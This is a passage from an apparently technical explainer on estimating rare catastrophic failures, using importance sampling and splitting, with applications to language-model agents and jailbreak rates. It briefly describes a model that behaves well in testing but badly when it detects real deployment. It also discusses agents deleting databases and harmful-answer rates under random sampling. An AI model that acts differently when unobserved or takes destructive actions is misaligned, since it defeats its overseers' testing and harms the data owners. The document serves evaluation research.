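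√((S/p₀² − 1)/n), where S = ∫_A w(x)² g(x) dx = ∫_A w(x) f(x) dx

In the example, the assessor can shift the normal distribution so that its mean is 5.2. Half of the runs now end in catastrophe, and the weights are

w(x) = exp(−5.2x + 13.52)

A run at 5.2 has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and a run at 6.2 has a weight of only 7 × 10⁻⁹. Putting w into the formula for S and completing the square gives

S = e^27.04 × P(Z > 10.4) ≈ 6.86 × 10⁻¹⁴

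where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by p₀² gives 6.91, so the relative error is √(5.91/n). It reaches 10% at about 600 runs, which take ten minutes.

The ideal proposal is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure. Its density is f(x)/p₀ inside A and 0 outside, so every weight equals p₀ and a single run gives p₀ exactly. But the density depends on p₀, which the assessor is trying to find. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, point out that even someone who could sample from it could not calculate the weights.

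A proposal can still come close to the ideal. If the assessor knows that the boundary is at 5.2, she can draw X as 5.2 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/5.2. The weights then vary so little that a single run has a relative error of about 7%.

Sampling that makes catastrophes as frequent as possible can be inefficient for estimating their probability. With the mean shifted to 8, 99.7% of runs end in catastrophe, but reducing the error to 10% takes about 27,000 runs, because most draws land far beyond the catastrophe threshold of 5.2, while most of the catastrophe probability lies just past it. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) shows that finding a rare event quickly and estimating its probability can call for different proposals.

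### How to find a proposal

The shift to 5.2 is a case of exponential tilting, which multiplies the nominal density by e^(θx) and rescales it to make the total probability 1. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 moves its mean by θ without changing its shape. For many other standard distributions, tilting also produces a member of the same family, so the weights have a simple formula. The assessor still has to choose θ, and with a thousand inputs she has to choose a thousand values.

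The cross-entropy method chooses them from simulation results. It looks within a chosen family for the proposal closest to the ideal distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(ideal density/proposal density) over draws from the ideal distribution. The closest normal proposal has the same mean as the ideal distribution, and the assessor can estimate that mean with a weighted average of the runs that failed.

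At first there are no failed runs to average. Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, that the method deals with this by temporarily lowering the threshold. The following figures for the stress example ignore random variation and assume that the assessor uses the top 10% of runs in each round and keeps the standard deviation at 1. The top tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28 and has a mean of 1.76, which becomes the mean of the next proposal. The next two rounds move it to 3.32 and then 4.80. More than a tenth of the runs then exceed 5.2, so the assessor can use the real threshold, and the mean settles at 5.38. This proposal also needs about 600 runs.

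Minimizing this divergence reduces the number of runs needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions this number is roughly e raised to the power of the divergence. In the example, that is about 5 runs for the shifted proposal and 10 million for plain simulation. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and getting the error down to 10% takes more runs in both cases.

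If the method also fits the standard deviation, the best-fitting normal proposal has a mean of 5.38 and a variance of only 0.031. According to Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, the estimator has infinite variance in a case like this whenever the fitted variance is below 1/2. The proposal's density falls much faster than the nominal density far above 5.2, so a rare draw there has an enormous weight. They also proved that the estimate still converges to the right value, and that the number of runs needed does not have to grow in proportion to 1/p₀. Most estimates will be good, but the assessor can't rely on the usual standard error. Keeping the variance at 1 avoids the problem here, and Owen recommends heavier-tailed proposals in general.

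The assessor can calculate where failures are most likely instead of learning this from simulated failures. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the most likely failure is the point in A closest to the origin, which engineers call the design point. An optimizer can search for it. Engineers often approximate the boundary of A there by a curved surface and calculate the probability directly. In one dimension, this approximation gives f(5.2)/5.2 = 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, which is 3.5% too high. The assessor can use the approximation as a check, or move the proposal's mean to the design point and simulate.

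Such a shift slowly becomes less efficient as the event becomes rarer. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, the one-dimensional example would need about 900 runs instead of 600. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, derive this growth for more general problems and offer two ways to stop it. The first keeps the shifted proposal and uses the same runs to estimate the probability for a curved approximation of the boundary, for which the exact answer is known. The two estimates have similar errors, so subtracting the second estimate's known error removes most of the error in the first. The second method replaces the proposal with one that is exponential in the direction leading into the failure region and adjusted for the boundary's curvature. They tested six methods on a random process with 4,000 inputs, at probabilities down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The second method's relative error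 fell as the event became rarer, and combining the two methods gave the smallest error.

Li and colleagues' method requires gradients from the simulator, a smooth boundary and a single design point that dominates all other failures. They acknowledge that the last condition is hard to verify with many inputs, and that the method can do worse than plain simulation if the condition is false.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

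Splitting doesn't need a proposal. The assessor chooses a severity score and a series of rising levels, L₁ to L_k, with the catastrophe at the last one. A run above one level is also above all the lower ones, so

p₀ = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × … × P(above L_k, given above L_(k−1))

In the stress example, seven levels could be set at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75 and 5.20. A tenth of all runs would pass the first level, and a tenth of the runs that passed each level would pass the next, so the probability of passing all seven would be 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷.

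The assessor might start with 1,000 runs, keep the 100 or so that pass the first level, and copy these until she has 1,000 again. If the simulator follows a system through time, each copy restarts from the moment its original crossed the level, with new random numbers. If the simulator draws all its inputs at the start, she changes each copy's inputs slightly, using a random step that preserves the nominal distribution, and undoes any change that takes the run back below the level. She then counts how many runs pass the second level and repeats the process for each later level.

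With n runs per level, each of the seven factors has a squared relative error of about 9/n, and their product has one of about 63/n. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes 6,300 runs per level, or about 44,000 in total. In practice it takes more, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. Splitting still needs far fewer runs than the billion required by plain simulation, though far more than the 600 required by importance sampling with a good proposal.

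The assessor rarely knows in advance where to put the levels, so she usually sets them as she goes, placing each one at the score that the top tenth of the current runs exceed. Choosing levels from the same runs adds a small bias, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. By the calculation above, the total computation is lowest when about a fifth of the runs pass each level. Letting through a tenth takes only 10% more computation than that minimum, but a hundredth takes three times the minimum.

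Splitting is better when nobody knows a good proposal but there is a score that rises gradually as a catastrophe approaches. It needs no gradients or weights, so the assessor can use it even if she can only run the simulator and can't calculate its probability densities. For the database agent, the score could combine the number of usable copies left with the time needed to restore them. Li and colleagues call such methods robust, but note that they typically lack strong guarantees of efficiency.

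Without a graded score, splitting takes as many runs as plain simulation. This would happen in a simulation of the PocketOS deletion, where the only rare step would be the one destructive call.

### A failure region that the proposal never reaches

Suppose the simulated system also loses records when X falls below −5.2, perhaps because very low load triggers an automatic cleanup that removes idle backups. The true p₀ is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the limit, but the assessor knows only about the failures above 5.2 and uses the proposal with mean 5.2.

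Under that proposal, a value below −5.2 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. In 600 runs, the assessor will see about 300 catastrophes, all from values above 5.2, and will report 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 10%. With 60,000 runs, she will report the same estimate with a relative error of 1%. Both estimates are half the true value, but the second looks more reliable.

The estimator is still correct on average, but this is no help in practice. About once in 10²⁵ runs, it would draw a value below −5.2 with a weight of at least 4 × 10¹⁷, and these rare weights would make up for the missing half. Its actual variance is about 10¹⁸ times that of plain simulation. The standard error looks small because the assessor calculates it only from the weights she has seen.

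Adaptive methods can also miss a failure region. Owen ran the cross-entropy method on two independent standard normal variables, with ten rounds of 1,000 draws. The method found the single failure region when failure meant that both variables exceeded 6. When failure meant that at least one exceeded 6, there were two main regions, and the proposal moved toward only one of them, so the estimate was about half the true probability. Splitting needs a score that rises toward every kind of catastrophe. If the assessor used X itself as the score, splitting would miss the failures below −5.2, because they would have the lowest scores.

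### Warning signs and their limits

Some bad proposals do leave visible signs. The commonest is weight degeneracy, in which a handful of runs have nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends on very few draws. Effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. Owen's example is a software project of ten tasks with random durations. The project takes 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. A proposal that made every task four times as long gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, and one run had 43% of the weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, the effective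 sample size was about 7,500, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%.

The effective sample size can also be misleadingly low or high. Over all 600 weights in the stress example, it would typically be below 5, but the estimate is still good because the largest weights belong to runs that end safely and so count as 0. Over the catastrophes alone, it is about 87, but it would be 87 whether or not there were failures below −5.2, because the formula uses only the weights of values that the proposal has drawn.

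Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance has the same weakness. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however hard the problem is. That number is far too large to matter in practice, but they also give an ordinary example, with binomial distributions, in which the estimated error is small long before the estimate is accurate. They suggest accepting the result only if the largest weight's share of the total is small on average, for example below 0.01. They also describe a case where this test fails, in which half of the target's probability is on a single point that the proposal almost never draws. R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance* shows that the largest weight's share can be small just before a huge weight is drawn.

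A bad value on these tests is a reason to reject a proposal, but passing them provides little information about regions the proposal hasn't sampled.

### Mixtures and repeated searches

A defensive mixture draws some runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from the proposal. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2, because the mixture's density is everywhere at least half the nominal density. The variance is therefore finite, and the assessor needs at most about twice as many runs as with plain simulation, however bad the proposal is. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines such a mixture with the cross-entropy method to estimate the error rates of language models.

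But a defensive mixture would almost certainly have missed the failures below −5.2, because each of its 300 nominal runs has only a 10⁻⁷ chance of landing there. To find that region with so few runs, the assessor needs a component aimed at it. An equal mixture of normal distributions centered at 5.2 and −5.2 corrects the estimate and brings the number of runs needed for a 10% error back to about 600. Owen recommends one component for each known way of failing, and mentions work on electrical grids that used about 5,000 such components.

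The assessor still has to learn that the second region exists. She can start the cross-entropy method or the search for a design point from many places and add a component for each region she finds. If each search is equally likely to end on either side, the chance that ten searches all end on the same side is 1 in 512. Some regions are much harder to find. If a search finds a region 1% of the time, she needs about 300 searches for a 95% chance of finding it, by the same calculation as the rule of three. She should also ask the engineers who run the storage system how it could fail, since one of them may already know about the cleanup job.

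### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

The usual standard error relies on having many runs and a finite variance. In 2026, researchers published several results on what importance sampling can guarantee with a limited number of runs.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds for any number of runs above one. With probability at least 1 − β,

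p₀ ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

V is the sample variance of the runs' contributions, where a run contributes its weight if it ends in catastrophe and 0 if it is safe. W is the largest possible contribution. The runs must be independent, and the assessor must be able to calculate both densities. Dietrich and colleagues use a defensive mixture to limit W. They tested the bound on a car's cruise control and on a simulated quadrotor drone whose true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, the bound for the drone was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for a standard bound from plain simulation.

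The bound is much less useful at 10⁻⁷. With a defensive mixture, the ceiling on W is always above 1, so at 95% confidence the last term alone stays above 10⁻⁷ until n reaches about 9 × 10⁷. By the rule of three, plain simulation needs only 3 × 10⁷ clean runs.

The assessor can get a much tighter upper bound if she can prove a lower ceiling, W, on the weights of failed runs. If catastrophes happen only above 5.2, no failed run under the shifted proposal can have a weight above 1.34 × 10⁻⁶. With that value for W, 10,000 runs would typically give an upper bound only about 8% above the estimate. But she would have to prove that no catastrophes happen elsewhere, including below −5.2.

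Wang and colleagues make their assumptions about the shape of the failure region. Their method, GeoIS, uses a mixture of two proposals around the design point. One draws points just inside a curved approximation of the boundary, and the other covers parts of the failure region that the approximation leaves out. They prove that, with high probability, the squared relative error after N runs is at most a constant divided by N, even for very rare events with many inputs. In their experiments, which included a model of portfolio losses and a diffusion equation, the squared relative error was up to several orders of magnitude smaller than with normal proposals.

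GeoIS requires inputs that are normal or can be converted to normal variables, and a boundary that is smooth near a single closest failure point. Its "no return" condition also requires every failure away from that point to be clearly less likely than the point itself. Losses at both 5.2 and −5.2 violate this condition because the two points are equally likely.

Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for the estimate to converge, but the condition is asymptotic, so it gives no error bound for a fixed number of runs. The estimate converges if and only if the weight of a failure drawn from the ideal proposal, divided by p₀, becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. This ratio is typically about 5 when all the failures are above 5.2, so 600 runs are plenty. If half of the failures are instead below −5.2, the ratio for that half is more than 10²⁴. Checking the condition would therefore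 expose the missing region immediately, but it requires already being able to draw failures from both sides.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only sampling error, not model error. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the disturbance model used to calculate such a probability comes from expert knowledge or data. If the real stress on the storage system had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the simulator's 1, the real probability of loss would be about 11 times the simulator's.

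## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents

The storage simulator reduces every action to one stress variable with a known distribution, but language models have no comparable variable. Their inputs and outputs are long strings of tokens, most of which don't show how close the agent came to issuing a destructive command. Since 2024, researchers have adapted importance sampling and splitting to language models, and they have checked some estimates at probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. However, those checks used small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word.

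### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A language model's failures can be rare because the inputs that trigger them are rare. They can also be rare because the model samples its output at random and has only a small chance of failing on an ordinary input. The total probability adds up both:

P(failure) = sum over inputs x of P(x) × P(failure, given x)

For the database agent, the input includes the request, the state of the database and everything its tools return. Suppose each job contains one irreversible action. In one version of the agent, 1 job in 100,000 has a misleading configuration file, and the agent destroys the records in 1% of those jobs. In another version, every job carries a risk of 10⁻⁷. Both versions have a total risk of 10⁻⁷, but they call for different tests. An assessor who studies the agent's outputs on one typical job would find no risk in the first version. Varying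 the jobs but using greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, would probably reveal no risk in either version.

A risk limit usually has to cover both sources. The exceptions are when the agent repeats one fixed job, so that only its outputs vary, or when it actually uses greedy decoding in live work, so that only its inputs do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate from a single input can be very misleading. Sampling jobs from real traffic helps, but a sample of 1,000 jobs would have only a 1% chance of including the misleading file.

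### Searching for rare inputs

Most later work on inputs starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would output a particular next token on random input. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words and scraps of Python code ending in a colon. In all eight, the tokens were independent of one another.

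For each model and distribution, the reference probabilities came from running the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The 256 target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536, with which direct sampling would almost never see a target. The smallest reference values are rough, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 50%.

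Two of the four methods are importance samplers. The first applies exponential tilting to each token position separately, raising the probabilities of tokens that tend to increase the target's logit. It can't represent combinations of tokens, as when the target appears only if the last two input tokens match. The second can, because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target logit.

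The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The simpler one records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a bell curve to the gaps, and calculates how often the target's logit would be the highest. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target, so it can give a positive estimate for an event that never occurred in the sample.

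ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that both importance samplers beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen constant for every token. The first importance sampler did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

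This ranking depended on a correction that an assessor couldn't make in practice. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, and fitting the curve required the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have these probabilities in deployment. Without the correction, an assessor who searched for inputs that make the database agent fail and found none would be left with an estimate of zero.

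### Methods that need no failing example

Importance sampling over inputs is at least as hard as finding one input that causes the failure. In ARC's example, a model computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit string. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string, so a search for one would fail. But treating the output as random still gives an estimate of the string's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶ or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

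ARC is concerned in practice about a model that behaves well in testing but badly when it detects that it is in real use. The cue might be as hard to find as an input that produces a given SHA-256 output. An assessor could define a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives some probability to anything the model might see after release, then use the model's internals to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. ARC would also like to train models to reduce this estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. A method that works without finding bad inputs could also reduce the risk from inputs that developers have missed.

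Quadratic Logit Decomposition is an early attempt at this, and its weak point is that it assumes independence. Two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme at the same time, or never be extreme together. Parulekar and Liu found that the method mainly overestimates the probabilities of rare events. Their own method fits a distribution to the recorded activations and applies splitting to that distribution instead of to the inputs.

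On Wu and Hilton's task, this approach had less bias. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. The splitting method's accuracy depends on whether the fitted distribution is right far beyond the recorded activations. Extending a curve of restore times to 72 hours poses the same difficulty.

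### Templates and black-box models

An agent's inputs often have more structure than random tokens, and failures can cluster on a few values. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found such clusters in grade-school math problems. The researchers turned nine problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

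The cross-entropy method can learn to sample failure-prone values more often. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model runs for an equally precise estimate. The final answer to each problem was a majority vote over several answers, which removes many of the failures caused by random output but leaves those caused by the input. For one model and template, raising the number of votes from 4 to 16 increased the reduction in model runs from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 16.

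"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, but the failure rates in these tests were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template that failed too rarely to study. The method learns from failures, so a round of sampling that produces none leaves the proposal unchanged. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, a round of 1,000 runs would contain a failure about once in 10,000 rounds. In the stress example, the assessor could lower the threshold for the first rounds, but an answer to a math problem is either right or wrong, so there is no threshold to lower.

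A graded score avoids this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a splitting method that only requires sending prompts and reading the responses. Each prompt starts as a list of 200 normally distributed random numbers, which a fixed mapping, built from a small open model's internal representation of words, turns into 40 tokens. The score measures how long the response is or how much it repeats itself. At each level, the method changes the numbers, not the words.

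RARETRAP used 3,700 queries to estimate the probability that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

These probabilities apply to the constructed prompts, not to real use. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by geometry, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. With a different small model behind the mapping, the estimated rate of overlong responses by NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B fell from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a common measure for comparing models, and claim accuracy only in the range where they compared four settings with direct sampling.

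For the database agent, the company could replace the artificial prompts with simulated jobs and use the number of surviving backups as the score. It would still have to show that each kind of job is about as common in the simulation as in real use.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

For a fixed prompt, the assessor wants to estimate the probability that the model's random choices lead to a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling.

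They then used importance sampling, with an altered version of the model as the proposal. The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. The comparison could not check lower rates, because a rate of 10⁻⁴ already means only one harmful answer in the 10,000 direct samples. Building and tuning the proposal also requires examples of harmful answers, which are hard to get when such answers are much rarer.

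*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples rare answers without training or altering a model. The method cuts a complete answer at some point and has the original model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring answers with a more extreme score. Repeating this many times gives a sample tilted toward the rare event, and combining samples with different amounts of tilt recovers the original probabilities. The simplest version needs no token probabilities, because the original model's probability cancels out of the calculation.

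Their test used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and one prompt about a rhinoceros. They scored each text on how hard it was to read and how probable it was under the model. With about the same number of generated tokens, the method reached much rarer texts than direct sampling did. But nobody knows the true probabilities in that range, and doubling the length of the random walk changed some estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues think the estimates are still of the right order of magnitude.

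The lowest verified probabilities for random outputs come from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also use an altered copy of the model as the proposal, but they adjust the copy automatically for each event, and they need no examples of the event to do so. A formula for the error of N runs explains what the adjustment has to achieve:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

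Here r is the share of the proposal's runs in which the event occurs, and D is the variance of those runs' weights divided by their squared mean. In the stress example with the mean shifted to 5.2, r was 0.5, so the first term was 1 and the second was about 4.9. Making the event more frequent reduces the first term but can increase the second if the copy learns to produce the event in only a few of the ways the original model would. Iterative Unalignment therefore penalizes the copy for departing from the original model, and strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

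Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was that a given token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose this event because its true probability is easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it outputs another one. Adding up these probabilities until the target appears, then averaging the totals over runs, gives an estimate of the event's probability. For the rarest reported events, the error in this estimate was about 1%.

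In tests on GPT-2 Small with 50-token outputs and event probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 runs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even when training the copy is counted, the saving for events in this range was on average more than 800-fold at each output length tested. With only 128 runs per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 15. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ with that much error would not show that the database agent is within its limit of 10⁻⁷, because the true probability could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

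An agent's disaster is more likely to involve several steps than a single token, and the savings were smaller for multi-step events. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, the total saving was 35-fold for the rarest event, which had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold for the rarest event, because the proposal had to cover six orders instead of one. For the most common events of both kinds, training the copy took far more computation than it saved.

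Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' method on their own single-token events. It estimated moderately rare events well but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even though its computing budget was somewhat larger than Iterative Unalignment's. The method's random walk makes local changes, so it can fail to reach answers very different in kind from the current one.

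Iterative Unalignment can also miss some failures, because it relies on a guide signal to set the direction in which it adjusts the copy. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. The signal can safely be too broad, because applying the exact definition of the event later removes the false hits. But if it is too narrow and leaves out some way of destroying the data, the proposal may almost never produce those failures, which then cause the same problem as the failures below −5.2.

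### Long trajectories

Agents produce much longer outputs than the 50 tokens in these tests. A run's importance weight is a product over every token in it:

weight = product over steps t of p(token t, given what came before) ÷ q(token t, given what came before)

Here p is the original model's probability and q is the proposal's. Small differences between them at each step multiply. Suppose half of the proposal's runs end in the failure. Suppose also that in these runs, each token adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1 to the logarithm of the weight, so each ratio is typically off by about 10%. For a run of L tokens, D is then e^(0.01L) − 1. The table below gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%.

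| Tokens altered by the proposal | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 230 |
| 100 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 million |
| 2,000 | about 10¹¹ |

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ by direct sampling takes about 10⁹ runs, and at 2,000 tokens this proposal would take a hundred times as many.

The assessor can reduce this problem by altering the model only at the tokens that matter, because a token drawn from the original model has a ratio of exactly 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this by switching back to the original model partway through an answer. If the database agent writes 10,000 tokens in a job but makes its risky choices in 100 of them, a proposal that alters only those 100 needs about 440 runs under the assumptions above. But the assessor must know which 100 they are, and an early misreading of a configuration file may matter more than the final command.

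Tool responses don't affect the weight as long as the simulated tools behave the same way under both distributions. If the assessor also makes backups fail more often, the weight needs a factor for that. For example, raising the rate of broken backups from 1 in 1,000 jobs to 1 in 2 multiplies the weight of each run with broken backups by 0.002.

Splitting avoids the product. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals and group its partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the event. Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and only 10 look dangerous. The method copies the dangerous answers until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thins out the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. The total weight stays the same, and every new token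 still comes from the original model.

The estimate is correct on average even when the method sorts the answers poorly, but it may then be no more efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues sort by the model's internal activations, which requires no training. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a related method, instead trains a function to steer partial answers toward the event. Yang and colleagues note that for a simple yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of the event, so it is limited by the same shortage of examples as other methods that learn from failures.

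### Labelling errors at low base rates

All these methods need something to decide which runs are failures. For tests with thousands of runs this is usually a classifier, often another language model acting as a judge. Suppose the database agent's true probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁷. The judge catches 90% of catastrophes and wrongly flags 1 safe run in 10,000. The share of runs it flags is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.0009 × 10⁻⁴

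The estimate is a thousand times the true probability, and only about 1 flagged run in 1,100 is a real catastrophe. A perfectly safe agent would have a flagged share of 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴, so the result hardly distinguishes this agent from a safe one. The judge's misses distort the estimate much less here. With no false positives, missing 10% of catastrophes would lower the estimate by only 10%, although a judge that misses one whole kind of catastrophe could lower it much more.

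To subtract the expected false positives, the assessor would have to know their rate very precisely. To estimate 10⁻⁷ to within 10%, she would need the false-positive rate to within 10⁻⁸, or one part in 10,000 of its value. That takes about 10⁸ observed false positives, and therefore 10¹² runs known to be safe. Checking every flagged run by hand would take less work. She could find 100 real catastrophes with about 1.1 billion runs and 110,000 reviews.

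Importance sampling cuts the number of reviews, but it can also hide the effect of the judge's false flags. The defensive mixture in the stress example draws 300 runs from the nominal distribution and 300 from the proposal. The judge has about a 3% chance of wrongly flagging one of the nominal runs. That run has a weight of about 2, so it adds 2/600, or 0.0033, to the estimate, which is 33,000 times the limit. The other 97% of the time, the estimate is close to 10⁻⁷ and looks fine. The average over many repetitions is still about 10⁻⁴, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags a run, not how often the catastrophe happens.

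A person can check the 150 or so flagged runs in such a batch. For the database agent, a script can do most of the checking by restoring the backups and comparing the records. A script that times out on 1 safe run in 10,000 would have the false-positive rate in this example, so it should run again on everything it flags. Repeating the check removes random errors, but not errors caused by a fault in the script.

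Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to correct for imperfect labels statistically. They study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Their method applies splitting to the activations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and estimates the probability of a flagged region A. It then converts this into the probability of a true jailbreak, T:

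P(T) = P(A) × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of A that consists of true jailbreaks, and recall is the share of true jailbreaks that fall in A. Both come from labelled examples. In the main test, the average relative error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.93%. Precision also depends on how common the event is. In the database example, precision is only 0.09%, and a correction measured on data with many failures would make the estimate far too high.

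The correction also treats the judge's verdicts as correct, because Llama Guard defines which answers count as jailbreaks. The researchers treat ordinary users as contributing almost no jailbreaks, and get the low overall rates by multiplying the success rate of attacks by a small assumed share of attackers. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers, those errors could be as numerous as the real jailbreaks at the lowest rates in the main test. SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true value, but not how far it may fall below it, so the guarantee can't show that an agent is within its risk limit.

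The same caution applies to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where one judge labelled both the importance samples and the direct samples. Agreement between the two estimates shows that the sampling works, but both estimates include the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events that a program can recognize exactly.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest probability verified | Main assumption |
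|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs, Wu and Hilton | Model weights | About 10⁻⁹, with a rough reference | The search finds the important failing inputs |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition, Wu and Hilton | Activations and output layer | About 10⁻⁹, with a rough reference | Two uncorrelated parts of an activation are independent |
| Splitting on activations, Parulekar and Liu | Activations and output layer | About 10⁻⁹, on the same task | The fitted distribution holds in the tail |
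| Cross-entropy method, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Responses to chosen inputs | About 10⁻⁴ | Failures cluster and appear in early rounds |
| RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues | Responses to chosen inputs | Estimates reach 2 × 10⁻⁴, with direct checks in four settings | The score rises toward failure, and the constructed prompts are relevant |
| Altered model as proposal, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Model weights | About 10⁻⁴ | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original |
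| Random walk over answers, Dorman and colleagues | Completions only, in the simplest version | About 10⁻⁵, in Yang and colleagues' test | The walk reaches every important kind of failure |
| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | Model weights | About 10⁻⁹ | The guide signal covers every important route to the event |
| SCARCE, Wang and colleagues | The judge's activations | About 10⁻⁴, obtained by scaling | The judge is right, and the correction fits the new data |

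## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

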